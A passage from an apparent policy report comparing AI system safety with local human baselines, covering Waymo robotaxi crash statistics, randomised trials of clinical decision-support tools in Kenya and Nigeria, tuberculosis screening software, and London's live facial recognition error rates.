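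In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction accounts for almost the whole difference. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is still 3.6 times the IIHS rate, most likely because of geography. Waymo's cars drove mostly in San Francisco itself during the study period, but the IIHS figures for human drivers cover a wider urban area that includes Oakland. Waymo's benchmark uses the counties where the company operates and gives extra weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Waymo's data also run for another 18 months and cover a service area that has grown. Many Californian crash records lacked coordinates, so IIHS had to match them to the area by place name.

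Waymo's benchmark fits the streets its cars use better and is probably the better guide to whether they make those streets safer, but Waymo has an interest in the result. The IIHS method is cruder but independent of the company. By both methods, Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers in the three cities with enough data, so that finding is more reliable than either percentage.

For a car that is only somewhat better than people, the choice of method can decide the case. The IIHS researchers left out injuries too slight for most people to report, so their injury rates for Waymo's own cars are a little under half of Waymo's. If the same were true of the new company's car, its rate would fall from 2.2 to about 1. It would then beat the IIHS baselines in both cities, although on Waymo's benchmarks it fails in Phoenix. (This is only illustrative, since the IIHS injury rates for Waymo's cars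 come from seven crashes in Phoenix and five in San Francisco.)

Even Waymo's cars could fail a strict rule. If San Francisco required robotaxis to have at most half as many crashes per mile as human drivers, the IIHS figures for all crashes would put the limit at 1.2 per million miles, and Waymo's cars would exceed it with 1.56. For injury crashes, they would meet the requirement on either source's figures.

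A local baseline can also change even if people drive the same way as before. Between 2023 and 2024, the IIHS crash rate for human drivers in Phoenix rose by 22 per cent, from 4.56 to 5.55, even though the number of crashes fell slightly, because the official estimate of miles driven dropped from 24.3 billion to 19.8 billion. In San Francisco, the estimated mileage jumped and the human rate fell by a quarter. Teoh and colleagues suspect an error in the data or a change in how states report mileage. A rule that reset its limit every year would have become laxer in Phoenix and stricter in San Francisco merely because the mileage estimates changed.

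Weighting the benchmark by district also makes it rise when the company sends more cars to dangerous streets. That is fair if the cars face the same dangers there as people do, but it means the company's choices affect the limit. A regulator that wants a relative threshold should therefore set the type of crash, the area and the correction for unreported crashes before it sees the company's results, and average the human crash record over several years.

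### RAND's model of the cost of waiting

If a regulator sets the limit too strictly, people keep driving themselves in the meantime. In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, tried to estimate how many more people could die as a result. Their report, *The Enemy of Good*, compared allowing automated cars once they were 10 per cent safer than the average American driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer.

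RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios RAND modelled. In the first, self-driving cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10 per cent safer than human drivers. They become about 90 per cent safer by 2035, account for 80 per cent of all miles after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, the cars don't go on sale until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. They reach 80 per cent of miles in 30 years but save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

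Much of the difference comes from the assumption that cars learn by driving on public roads. The cars introduced early are already nearly perfect five years before the late ones go on sale, so waiting never offers a safer car. If developers could make the same progress with test fleets and simulation, waiting would lead to fewer additional deaths. RAND found that early introduction saved more lives in the long term in every scenario, and in the near term in most. But Kalra warned that a backlash against one bad crash could halt the industry, and thought the right standard was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that her husband ran a robotics start-up and had worked on Google's driverless car.

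Events turned out differently from both scenarios. Companies offered taxi rides instead of selling driverless cars to the public, and Waymo's cars already have 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than their benchmark. Yet the total distance they have driven is less than 0.01 per cent of what Americans drive in a year. The number of lives Waymo saves now depends mostly on how fast its service spreads. RAND's question matters more for new companies whose cars are only slightly better than human drivers.

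RAND used a national average, which doesn't show who would bear the added risk of deploying self-driving cars early. By Koopman's state figures, a car 10 per cent safer than the national average would be almost twice as deadly as existing traffic in Massachusetts. Drivers there would have faced more danger at first so that the cars could improve for everyone.

The harm from delaying self-driving cars also depends on the local death rate. Suppose a car would cause 1 death per billion kilometres. At the rates in the first table, every billion kilometres that people drive instead leads to 6.8 additional deaths in the United States and 0.9 in Norway. A country with dangerous roads therefore has more reason to accept an imperfect car soon, as long as the car is as safe there as elsewhere.

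### Taking the record to other roads

When a robotaxi company opens in a new city, insurers must set a price before they have any local crashes to count. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, applies a standard insurance method called credibility theory. In its simplest form, the method estimates a city's risk as *Z* × (the city's own rate) + (1 − *Z*) × (the average of all cities), where *Z* is between 0 and 1. If a city's own rate is 4, the average is 8 and *Z* is 0.25, the estimate is 7.

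Jang used 648 Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles in four American metropolitan areas and found values of *Z* from 0.12 to 0.46, so even in cities where Waymo already operated, the estimate depended more on the pooled record than on the local one. A low *Z* can mean that a city has little data or that the cities are much alike. Similarity among the cities would support applying the pooled record to a fifth American city, but not to Lagos or Jakarta, because nobody knows whether they resemble the first four.

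Jang's model therefore also measures how similar places are, using features such as junctions, pedestrians and past crashes. Downtown Phoenix has more in common with downtown Austin than with its own suburbs, so distance is a poor measure of similarity. But the cars would have to run in about twelve cities to show whether including similarity improves the predictions. With a common default assumption about how much cities differ, the plausible range for a new city spanned several orders of magnitude, so Jang chose an assumption that gave a narrower range. New software adds to the uncertainty because each release can change how the car drives.

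Roads in poorer countries differ from those in Phoenix in ways that matter for safety. WHO reports that more than half of people killed on the world's roads are not in a car, and that nearly a third are motorcyclists. The number of motorcycles more than tripled between 2011 and 2025. In Waymo's cities, motorcycle crashes make up only about 4 per cent of the injury crashes expected under the human benchmark.

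Waymo's cars had 8 injury crashes with motorcycles where the benchmark predicts 43, and 7 with pedestrians where it predicts 93. If those reductions held everywhere, robotaxis might help most where few people travel by car. But with only 8 motorcycle crashes, the true reduction for motorcycles could be anywhere from about 63 to 92 per cent. And a car that copes with one motorcycle in the next lane may cope less well with twenty weaving around it at every junction, or may brake so often that it blocks the road.

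Robotaxis also run outside the richest countries. In China, the technology company Baidu began charging for rides in cars with nobody at the wheel in Wuhan and Chongqing in 2022. Chinese streets have many more scooters than American ones, so a good comparison from there would be more useful to Jakarta than another from Arizona. It would need published mileage, complete crash reports and a human benchmark for the same streets. Even in the United States, Waymo is the only company that volunteers its driverless mileage, according to IIHS, so outsiders cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates.

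Researchers without mileage data can still compare the mix of crash types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does this for every company that reports to NHTSA. If one type of crash falls by more than the total, it makes up a smaller share of the crashes that remain. In Waymo's figures, crashes between vehicles at junctions make up 39 per cent of the injury crashes the benchmark predicts but only 8 per cent of those its cars had. The method can mislead if used alone. Rear-end crashes rose from 17 to 48 per cent of the total, although their rate fell by almost half. A regulator with only these shares couldn't tell whether robotaxis were safer than local drivers.

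A supervised local trial would be a better test, and it could be short if it counted injuries instead of deaths. If the benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, 800,000 miles without one would show with 95 per cent confidence that the cars have a lower injury crash rate than local drivers. A hundred cars that each drove 150 miles a day would cover that distance in under two months. Many countries would find it harder to work out the human benchmark.

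### What a good average can hide

Philip Koopman, an American engineer who specialises in automated-car safety, doubts that a low average crash rate is enough, partly because of uncertainty, especially about deaths. At the American average of one death per 74 million miles, human traffic would produce between three and four deaths over the distance Waymo's cars have driven. With so few expected, a single death would leave the comparison inconclusive. Waymo says it hasn't yet driven enough miles to give a separate figure for deaths, and counts them together with serious injuries.

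Waymo's crash record also pools all its software releases, so years of good driving could mask a dangerous new version for a while. The company tests each version before release, but the crash record doesn't include those tests. Koopman suggested a target of 100 times better than human drivers, partly to allow for such unknowns. Waymo's cars are about 19 times better than their benchmark on serious injuries.

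Koopman also worries that a car could be safer overall while shifting risk onto particular people. Waymo's figures so far show lower risk for people outside cars, with 93 per cent fewer injury crashes for pedestrians, 86 per cent fewer for cyclists and 82 per cent fewer for motorcyclists. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars collided with cyclists 19 per cent more often per mile than human drivers did, but this estimate is based on three crashes, and the true rate could be anything from 62 per cent lower than the human rate to nearly four times as high. Neither source gives separate results for children, so a regulator could not use them to check whether children are as safe as adults around these cars.

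His other objection concerns negligence. He and Widen would require automated cars to drive almost without negligence however good their average is, just as a court would not excuse a driver for running a red light because of ten clean years. A crash rate that ignores fault can't show whether a car drives negligently. Teoh and colleagues looked at who caused each crash and judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64. But crash data still leave out cars that run a red light and hit nobody.

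A single crash can also matter more to the public than the average crash rate. Cruise, a rival of Waymo's, took its driverless cars off the road in October 2023 after one dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Federal investigators have opened an inquiry into the January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school. Waymo's crash rate per million miles doesn't show whether the car drove carelessly in that crash.

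### Empty cars, newer cars and extra trips

Nobody assigned trips to robotaxis or human drivers at random, so some of the difference in crash rates may have causes other than driving quality. For example, robotaxis often travel empty. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in crashes were empty, and those crashes were less likely to injure anyone. Waymo replies that its figures also count people outside the car, and that crashes in which an airbag goes off have fallen by 82 per cent too. Its airbags work even when the car is empty, so that figure doesn't depend on having someone inside.

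Robotaxis are also newer than most cars, which raises Koopman and Widen's concern that safety gains from modern brakes could be attributed to the computer driver. Insurance claims allow a partial check. In a study of 25.3 million miles that Jang describes, Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall and 90 per cent fewer than the latest human-driven models. Newer equipment therefore explains little of the difference, although the study counted only two injury claims against Waymo.

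The comparison also covers all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, because nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive in each city. UN rules set a stricter standard, that of a competent and careful driver. If such drivers have a third fewer crashes than average, as Goodall estimated, Waymo's cars would still have 57 per cent fewer injury crashes than competent drivers in Phoenix on the company's own benchmark. On the IIHS figures for all crashes in San Francisco, Waymo's cars would have about the same crash rate as competent drivers, at 1.56 per million miles against 1.60.

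Crash rates per mile do not account for how many miles people travel or how they would have travelled otherwise. With 82 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile, a robotaxi could drive about five and a half miles for every human-driven mile it replaced before injury crashes increased. But a robotaxi trip does not reduce human driving if the passenger would otherwise have taken the bus, and the robotaxi may drive extra miles empty to collect the next passenger. To find out whether a city's roads became safer overall, a researcher would need to compare total injuries there with those in similar cities that had no robotaxis.

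## Controlled trials: clinical AI where clinicians are few

Robotaxi passengers choose their own rides, which leaves some doubt about why the cars crash less. Researchers can test a medical tool more strictly by giving it to some clinicians at random and comparing their patients with other clinicians' patients. Much of the case for local thresholds relies on the claim that even an imperfect AI tool is a gain where the alternative is an overstretched clinician or none. Recent randomized studies in Africa provide evidence on that claim.

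Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, while OECD countries average 3.9, according to *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). Clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide much of Kenya's primary care. One of them, Vyonne Njeri, says in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that her team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to call on.

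### Fewer errors in the notes

Njeri works for Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Its tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the patient's record while the clinician fills it in, but the clinician still makes every decision. A green mark means the model found no concerns, and a yellow one offers advice that the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert appears when the model detects a serious problem, and the clinician must acknowledge it before going on.

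*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 of the clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave the tool to about half of the clinicians at each clinic, chosen at random, so clinical officers with the tool were compared with the same kind of clinical officers working without it. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table gives the results for the main period, which began in March. The figures in the first two columns are approximate, calculated from the reductions the study reports.

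| Type of error | Visits with an error, without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% (22 to 41) |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1 to 19) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7 to 24) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7 to 18) |

The tool prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits, but nearly half of all treatment plans still contained errors.

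Coaching also contributed to this result. In February, when clinicians had the tool but little encouragement to use it, treatment errors fell by only 4 per cent, which could have been chance. Penda then tracked how each clinician responded to red alerts and sent colleagues to coach them. The share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved fell from 35–40 per cent to 20 per cent. A ministry that bought the software without the coaching might see little or no reduction in errors.

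There are also reasons to doubt the size of the improvement. OpenAI paid for the study and helped analyse it. Two physicians rating the same visit agreed only modestly more often than chance on whether it contained an error, and the panel worked from notes without seeing the patients. When Penda's staff phoned patients eight days after their visits, 3.8 per cent of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3 per cent in the other group. That difference could also be due to chance, and about 60 per cent of patients had no follow-up data. Nicholas Okumu, a Kenyan surgeon, warned against "premature celebration" of the result in *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* (2026).

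### A randomised trial of patients' outcomes

Agweyu and colleagues tested whether AI Consult improved patients' outcomes. Between April and July 2025, they enrolled 9,691 patients at all 16 Penda clinics. They randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use AI Consult and 51 to use the same record system without it. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Kenyan family physicians judged each case without knowing which group the patient was in.

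Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2 per cent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 per cent). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, however, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The true effect could therefore range from a large benefit to a small harm. In absolute terms, the estimate was 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, ranging from 13 fewer to 1 more.

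There were 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, and reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. The tool cost about 4 cents per patient. Clinicians who had it spent about 15 cents less per patient on antibiotics, though they prescribed them to feverish patients about as often as clinicians without it.

AI Consult fails a relative threshold with *k* = 1 if the developer must show that patients do better than before. If the developer must show only that they do not do much worse, the result is fairly good, because the upper end of the range is 1 extra failure per 1,000 patients on a baseline of about 20. Agweyu and colleagues had not set a margin for this in advance, so they do not claim to have shown that the tool is as safe as ordinary care. Kenya's medical device regulator did not have to choose between these standards because it had decided that the product was outside its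 remit.

### How raw and adjusted results can point different ways

Treatment failed in more patients in the tool group, although the adjusted odds of failure were lower. This can happen when more of that group attend clinics where treatment fails more often. In the invented example below, it happens even though the tool cuts failures by a quarter at both clinics.

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
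|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 72 of 2,400 (3%) | 48 of 1,200 (4%) |
| Clinic B | 12 of 1,600 (0.75%) | 28 of 2,800 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 84 of 4,000 (2.1%) | 76 of 4,000 (1.9%) |

The real groups were also unevenly spread across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic treated 23 per cent of the AI group but 9 per cent of the other group, while the Pipeline clinic treated 2 per cent of the AI group and 13 per cent of the other. If treatment failed more often at clinics that treated a larger share of the AI group, that would explain the reversal. The adjusted figure would then be the fairer comparison, but there were only 196 failures from which to separate the tool's effect from the effects of 16 clinics and 103 clinicians.

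### Why better decisions may not show up in outcomes

An independent panel rated the trial's diagnoses and treatment plans higher when clinicians had the tool, which fits the earlier study. Several things could prevent these higher-rated decisions from improving outcomes.

Much of primary care deals with common conditions, some of which clear up by themselves, one of the researchers notes in University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Better decisions may therefore make little difference to how patients fare. If the tool prevents 72 treatment errors per 1,000 visits, as in the first study, and one error in 50 leads to treatment failure, it would prevent between one and two failures per 1,000 patients. The trial was large enough to detect a drop from 20 failures per 1,000 patients to 10. One of its authors told NPR that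 detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

Some errors also cause harm later, as with untreated high blood pressure, which rarely harms anyone within 14 days. But the trial found no evidence that clinicians diagnosed and treated high blood pressure more often with the tool, or that their use of antibiotics or malaria drugs improved. These results suggest that the short follow-up is not the whole explanation, although some of the comparisons involved few patients.

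The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92 per cent safe and appropriate, or mostly so, but clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20 per cent of cases and ignored it in 23 per cent. The panel thought 72 per cent of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified.

Penda may also have had less room to improve than most clinics. In 2019 and 2020 it introduced simple electronic reminders that used no AI. Within a year, these and other quality measures helped its clinicians go from following national guidelines 40 per cent of the time, the national average, to over 90 per cent. The same AI tool might do more good at a worse clinic, or less if that clinic has no electronic records and nobody to coach its staff.

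### Mistakes corrected and mistakes introduced

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of the tool's first version, in which physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 2024. They found safety concerns in the clinicians' first notes in 37 per cent of cases. The tool gave potentially harmful advice in 7.8 per cent, most often by suggesting an unsuitable drug.

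The tool looks much safer than the clinicians on these figures, but it only commented on their work, so it should be judged by how it changed their final notes. It removed a risk in 118 cases. In 67 others, clinicians adopted some or all of its harmful advice. This is a net benefit if the cases count equally, but a regulator that counted a harm caused as twice as bad as a harm prevented would reject this version, because the 67 cases would count as 134. The comparison is rough because the reviewers judged possible harms of different severity, and they found no patient whom the bad advice had actually hurt.

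### Nigeria: when the reviewers meet the patients

Ratings based on notes have a particular weakness when the tool being tested helps write the notes. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers examined 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each, then revised it after reading comments from a large language model (LLM), the type of AI behind chatbots. A physician separately examined each patient, provided the treatment, and later rated both plans without being told which was which. The study therefore compared each revised plan with the one the same health worker had written unassisted a few minutes earlier.

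The health workers said the tool had helped them give better care in 95 per cent of cases, and they changed their prescriptions in 54 per cent. But the physicians, who had found errors in 64 per cent of the original plans, saw almost no improvement. The share of plans that left out a needed drug fell by 2.5 percentage points from 38 per cent, while useless tests became slightly more common. Laboratory tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary infections showed no significant increase in the number of cases the health workers would have detected with the tool.

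Academic doctors who read only the notes from 59 selected cases judged that the comments had cut the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. But the physicians who had met those patients put the reduction at under 4 points, which could be chance. Much of the disagreement concerned high blood pressure, and the academics may have been right about its long-term dangers. Even so, the gap is a reason to be cautious about the fall in errors at Penda, which was also judged from notes.

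Abaluck and colleagues also found that the health workers followed about a third of the recommendations but were barely better than chance at choosing the ones that would bring their plan closer to the physician's. Regulators often rely on a human to catch an AI system's mistakes. That safeguard is likely to be weakest where the human has the least training, which is also where the case for a lenient threshold is strongest.

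### What the tools have been compared with

Other researchers have compared models with local clinicians using written questions and cases. Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, collected 5,609 questions from community health workers in Rwanda and compared five models' answers with those of local clinicians. Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, made a similar comparison in Kenya with 507 written cases.

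| Study | Comparator | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Korom and colleagues, Kenya | Clinical officers without the tool | Errors in notes |
| Agweyu and colleagues, Kenya | Clinical officers without the tool | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Abaluck and colleagues, Nigeria | The same health workers before they saw the AI's comments | Ratings by physicians who met the patients, and laboratory tests |
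| Rutunda and colleagues, Rwanda | Local clinicians | Quality of written answers |
| Mwaniki and colleagues, Kenya | Local clinicians | Quality of written answers |

None of these studies compares AI with no care at all, which is the comparison people usually have in mind when they say a flawed tool is better than nothing. Two planned studies come a little closer, though in both a health worker still sees the patient. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of recorded consultations between community health workers and patients in Rwanda. PATH's *CHEWA* (2025) describes a plan to test a voice assistant that Nigerian health workers can use even when no physician is free to take a call.

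The trials test the claim only where patients already see an overstretched clinician. In that setting, adding an AI tool has improved the notes but has not yet been shown to improve patients' health. The claim may well be true where patients would otherwise see nobody, but the case for it there is inferred from the danger of untreated illness. A health ministry could test it by introducing a tool in a random order to villages without a clinic and comparing deaths and hospital admissions across the villages.

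### Tuberculosis: the same minimum everywhere

Many places with a lot of tuberculosis have few people who can read a chest X-ray, but software can check X-rays for signs of the disease without a specialist. In 2021 WHO recommended that such software could replace human readers when screening people aged 15 and over. WHO's minimum targets for a test used to decide who needs further testing are 90 per cent sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom it detects) and 70 per cent specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it clears).

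These targets are minimums that don't depend on the local baseline, so they are the same in a city with plenty of radiologists and a district with none. But the same accuracy produces very different results in different places, as the table shows for software that just meets both targets.

| Per 1,000 people screened | 1% have tuberculosis | 10% have tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|
| Cases found | 9 | 90 |
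| Cases missed | 1 | 10 |
| False alarms | 297 | 270 |
| False alarms per case found | 33 | 3 |

Requiring the same minimum accuracy everywhere therefore does not set a maximum risk. Where the disease is ten times as common, the software misses ten times as many people, but it also finds ten times as many. False alarms matter more where the disease is rarer, because each one leads to a laboratory test, which costs money. The software gives every image a score, and WHO encourages health programmes to choose the score that triggers a laboratory test to suit their own patients and budgets.

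WHO's minimum has the same drawback as the limit of 6 harms per million in Region H. Software that found only 80 per cent of cases would fail it, yet in a district with no reader, that software would find 80 people per 1,000 whom nobody is finding now. The minimum is easy to defend as long as products that meet it are available at a price poor countries can afford, because then banning the weaker software does patients very little harm.

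### Moving a tool from one place to another

A product that meets a minimum standard in one hospital can fall below it in another. AI Consult's first version flagged a blood oxygen level of 95 per cent as abnormal, although that is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. It also read "FGC", a local abbreviation for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". The model made things up or misread the record in only 3.4 per cent of cases, and its advice fitted Kenyan guidelines in 99 per cent, but Penda had written those guidelines into the tool's instructions. Penda also had to keep adjusting the second version, which at first warned clinicians when children had no blood pressure reading, although the clinics do not routinely measure children's blood pressure.

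Poor conditions can also stop a tool from giving a result. Google's software for detecting diabetic eye disease had done well in the laboratory, but Google's own researchers reported in 2020 that it rejected about a fifth of the photographs nurses took during its first six months in Thai clinics, often because the lighting was bad. The affected patients were not misdiagnosed, but they had to see a specialist elsewhere, which the software was meant to spare them.

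*Navigating ethical, regulatory, and implementation barriers to AI in healthcare* (Shahid, Nisha and colleagues, 2026) reviews 60 sources and reports that over 60 per cent of AI tools in poorer countries rely on data from rich ones, and that locally trained models predict 25 to 30 per cent better. The review did not assess the quality of its sources, so these figures are a reason for caution about foreign test results, but a regulator could not use them to adjust those results. Region H would be safer measuring *r* in its own clinics, as argued earlier about foreign approvals.

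### When the tool beats well-resourced doctors

So far the tools have been imperfect aids for clinicians with limited training. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study of MAI-DxO. The system uses several AI agents to question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. On very hard cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it was right 80 per cent of the time and the physicians 47 per cent, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

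If a system performed this well in practice, much of the dispute over local baselines would disappear. A diagnostic system that caused 4 harms per million cases would cause less harm than clinicians in both Region H (20) and Region L (5) and would meet a uniform limit of 6, so nobody would need to argue that poorer patients should accept a lower standard.

Software is easy to copy, so Region H could soon have the best tool that Region L has, and a developer could no longer justify selling Region H a weaker version by pointing to its local clinicians. Region L would have to explain why it still let its doctors diagnose patients unaided. Both regions would have to decide whether a clinician should be able to overrule the system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a trial in which 50 physicians scored 76 per cent on written cases with GPT-4's help and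 74 per cent without it, while GPT-4 scored 92 per cent by itself. A rule that keeps a human in charge may therefore lose most of the benefit of a better model.

It is too early to count on this. The Microsoft study used simulated cases and did not establish whether patients would do better (EconoTimes, *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, 2026). The company plans a study in a hospital. Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that specialists or teams of doctors usually handle cases this hard, and that none took part in the comparison. The system can also order any test for the simulated patient. A clinic in Region H may have no scanner and a laboratory that opens twice a week, and most of its patients have fevers and coughs rather than the rare diseases reported in medical journals.

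The Kenyan results do not show what today's models could do. Both Penda studies used GPT-4o, which newer models have far surpassed, and Agweyu and colleagues describe their findings as a snapshot of one model at one time. Newer models should give better advice, but they will help less than their test scores suggest if clinicians still wholly or partly ignore four-fifths of that advice.

### Rare harms, follow-up care and hiring

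A trial is a good way to estimate the average benefit for the patients in it, but not to find rare harms. If about 4,700 patients use a tool and it seriously harms none of them, researchers can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate of serious harm is below about 640 per million. In the running example, Region H's clinicians cause serious harm at a rate of 20 per million, so the tool could still be 30 times as dangerous as they are. Only monitoring after launch can settle this, and it has to cover far more patients than any trial has so far.

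Trials can also miss what happens after the diagnosis. Njeri told NPR that a yellow alert led her to listen to a baby's heart, and that a specialist then confirmed a defect she would otherwise have missed. The baby started on medication and may need surgery. In a district with no heart specialist, the same alert would have been just as accurate but might not have changed the baby's care. A benefit measured in Nairobi therefore depends partly on the hospitals there.

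The effect of clinical AI on hiring is the hardest to test. A finance ministry may decide to train fewer clinicians if it hears that AI can do their work, and no comparison between clinicians with and without a tool would detect that. In the Penda trial, for example, both groups had the same clinics and the same kind of staff. Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) argues that automation can weaken governments' incentive to invest in people, and recommends that funders pay for staff and infrastructure along with AI tools.

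The loss could outweigh the gain. Suppose every trial of a tool shows that it cuts the harm Region H's clinicians cause from 20 per million cases to 16, but the ministry then leaves so many posts empty that a fifth of patients go untreated. If untreated illness causes 60 harms per million cases, the overall rate rises from 20 to about 25 (0.8 × 16 + 0.2 × 60).

Hiring is also the comparator supporters of AI tools most often leave out. Abaluck and colleagues cite a large randomised trial in Nigeria which found that adding a physician to a public clinic significantly improved quality of care and patients' health. A physician costs far more than the software's 4 cents a patient, so a ministry may reasonably choose the software. To know what it is giving up, the ministry would need a trial that offered some districts the tool, some the money for extra staff and some both, and that counted harm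 among all residents, including those who never reached a clinic.

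## Studies of policing and courts: does high crime justify more error?

In policing, the person an AI system wrongly singles out is usually not the person it protects, whereas a patient who bears the errors of a diagnostic tool at least gets a diagnosis from it. Cameras that pick wanted people out of a crowd may spare a shopkeeper a robbery, but a passer-by who looks like a wanted person has to prove who he is.

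The local baseline is also less clear. In the earlier examples, *r* and *b* measured the same harm. For policing, that would mean comparing the system's mistaken stops and arrests with those that officers make without it. But people who cite local conditions to defend a system usually mean the crime rate, which measures a different harm that falls mostly on different people.

### What more crime does to an alert

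Live face recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. Suppose a system finds 90 per cent of the wanted people who pass it and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of everyone else. In the last column of the table, we assume that police loosen the setting until the system wrongly flags 1 in 100 but finds no more wanted people.

| Per million passers-by | 1 in 10,000 is wanted | 1 in 1,000 is wanted | 1 in 1,000 is wanted, looser setting |
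|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted people found | 90 | 900 | 900 |
| Innocent people flagged | 1,000 | 999 | 9,990 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 8% | 47% | 8% |

With ten times as many wanted people in the crowd, a larger share of alerts are correct and officers waste much less time. But the number of innocent people flagged hardly changes, so they are no better off. Someone who walked past the camera 250 times a year would have about a 22 per cent chance of at least one false alert in either place, if the risk on each pass were independent. In reality, the risk is concentrated on people who resemble someone on the list, and they may be stopped repeatedly.

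The last column shows what can go wrong with a rule that only requires a certain share of alerts to be right. Such a rule works like a relative threshold. The high-crime district could flag ten times as many innocent people as the low-crime one and still report the same 8 per cent. High crime can be a reason to use a system with a given error rate, but accepting a higher error rate needs a separate justification.

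### Live face recognition in London

London's system makes far fewer mistakes than the one in the table. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that the force scanned more than three million faces in that time and had ten false alerts, none of which led to an arrest. That is about one false alert per 300,000 faces. At that rate, about 96 per cent of alerts would be correct even if only 1 passer-by in 10,000 was wanted.

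But a low error rate does not guarantee a useful system. The British Transport Police spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces at London railway stations, which produced one false match and no arrests, as Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. In Croydon, in south London, about 470,000 people passed the Met's fixed cameras during a six-month pilot that led to 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The difference in arrests may come from different watchlists as well as different crowds.

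Small trials can also make a system look more accurate than it is. Sussex Police called their system "100 percent" accurate after it scanned 180,000 faces and produced 61 correct alerts, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. At the Met's error rate, a force that scanned that many faces would more likely than not see no false alerts.

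The Met decides where to put its cameras partly by a local baseline. Its September 2024 policy allows them in crime hotspots, which are areas a few hundred metres across. The judges Holgate and Farbey (2026) explain in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* that an area qualifies if its crime rate, or the speed at which crime is rising, is in the top quarter for its police command area. A quarter of each command area therefore qualifies on crime rate alone, however safe the command area is. If crime halved everywhere in London, there would be as many hotspots as before. A hotspot in a quiet suburb may also have less crime than an ordinary street in the centre.

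### How watchlists raise the error rate

Crime can also increase the burden on innocent people by making watchlists longer. The software compares each face with everyone on the list, so more names mean more chances of a false match. Holgate and Farbey describe tests of the Met's system in which the National Physical Laboratory found one false match per 60,000 faces with 1,000 names on the list and one per 6,000 with 10,000. Tests for Essex Police found the same pattern, with one per 57,000 for a list of 1,800 images and one per 5,700 for 18,000, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex police trial*. The Met's lists averaged about 15,500 names in the eight months to May 2025.

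If one city has ten times as many wanted people as another and puts them all on its list, it will catch about ten times as many of them and flag ten times as many innocent people. The share of alerts that are correct stays the same, so that measure doesn't show the increase in innocent people flagged.

Police can offset this by raising the matching threshold, but they then miss more of the people they are looking for. The Met raised its threshold from 0.6 to 0.64 in July 2024. Between January and early September that year, it had one false alert per 33,435 faces, about nine times the later rate.

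The burden may also fall unevenly. Eight of the Met's ten false alerts were of Black people. The force said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether chance is a good explanation depends on what share of the people who walked past were Black. If half were, eight or more of ten false alerts would involve Black people by chance about one time in 18. If a quarter were, the figure would be about one in 2,400.

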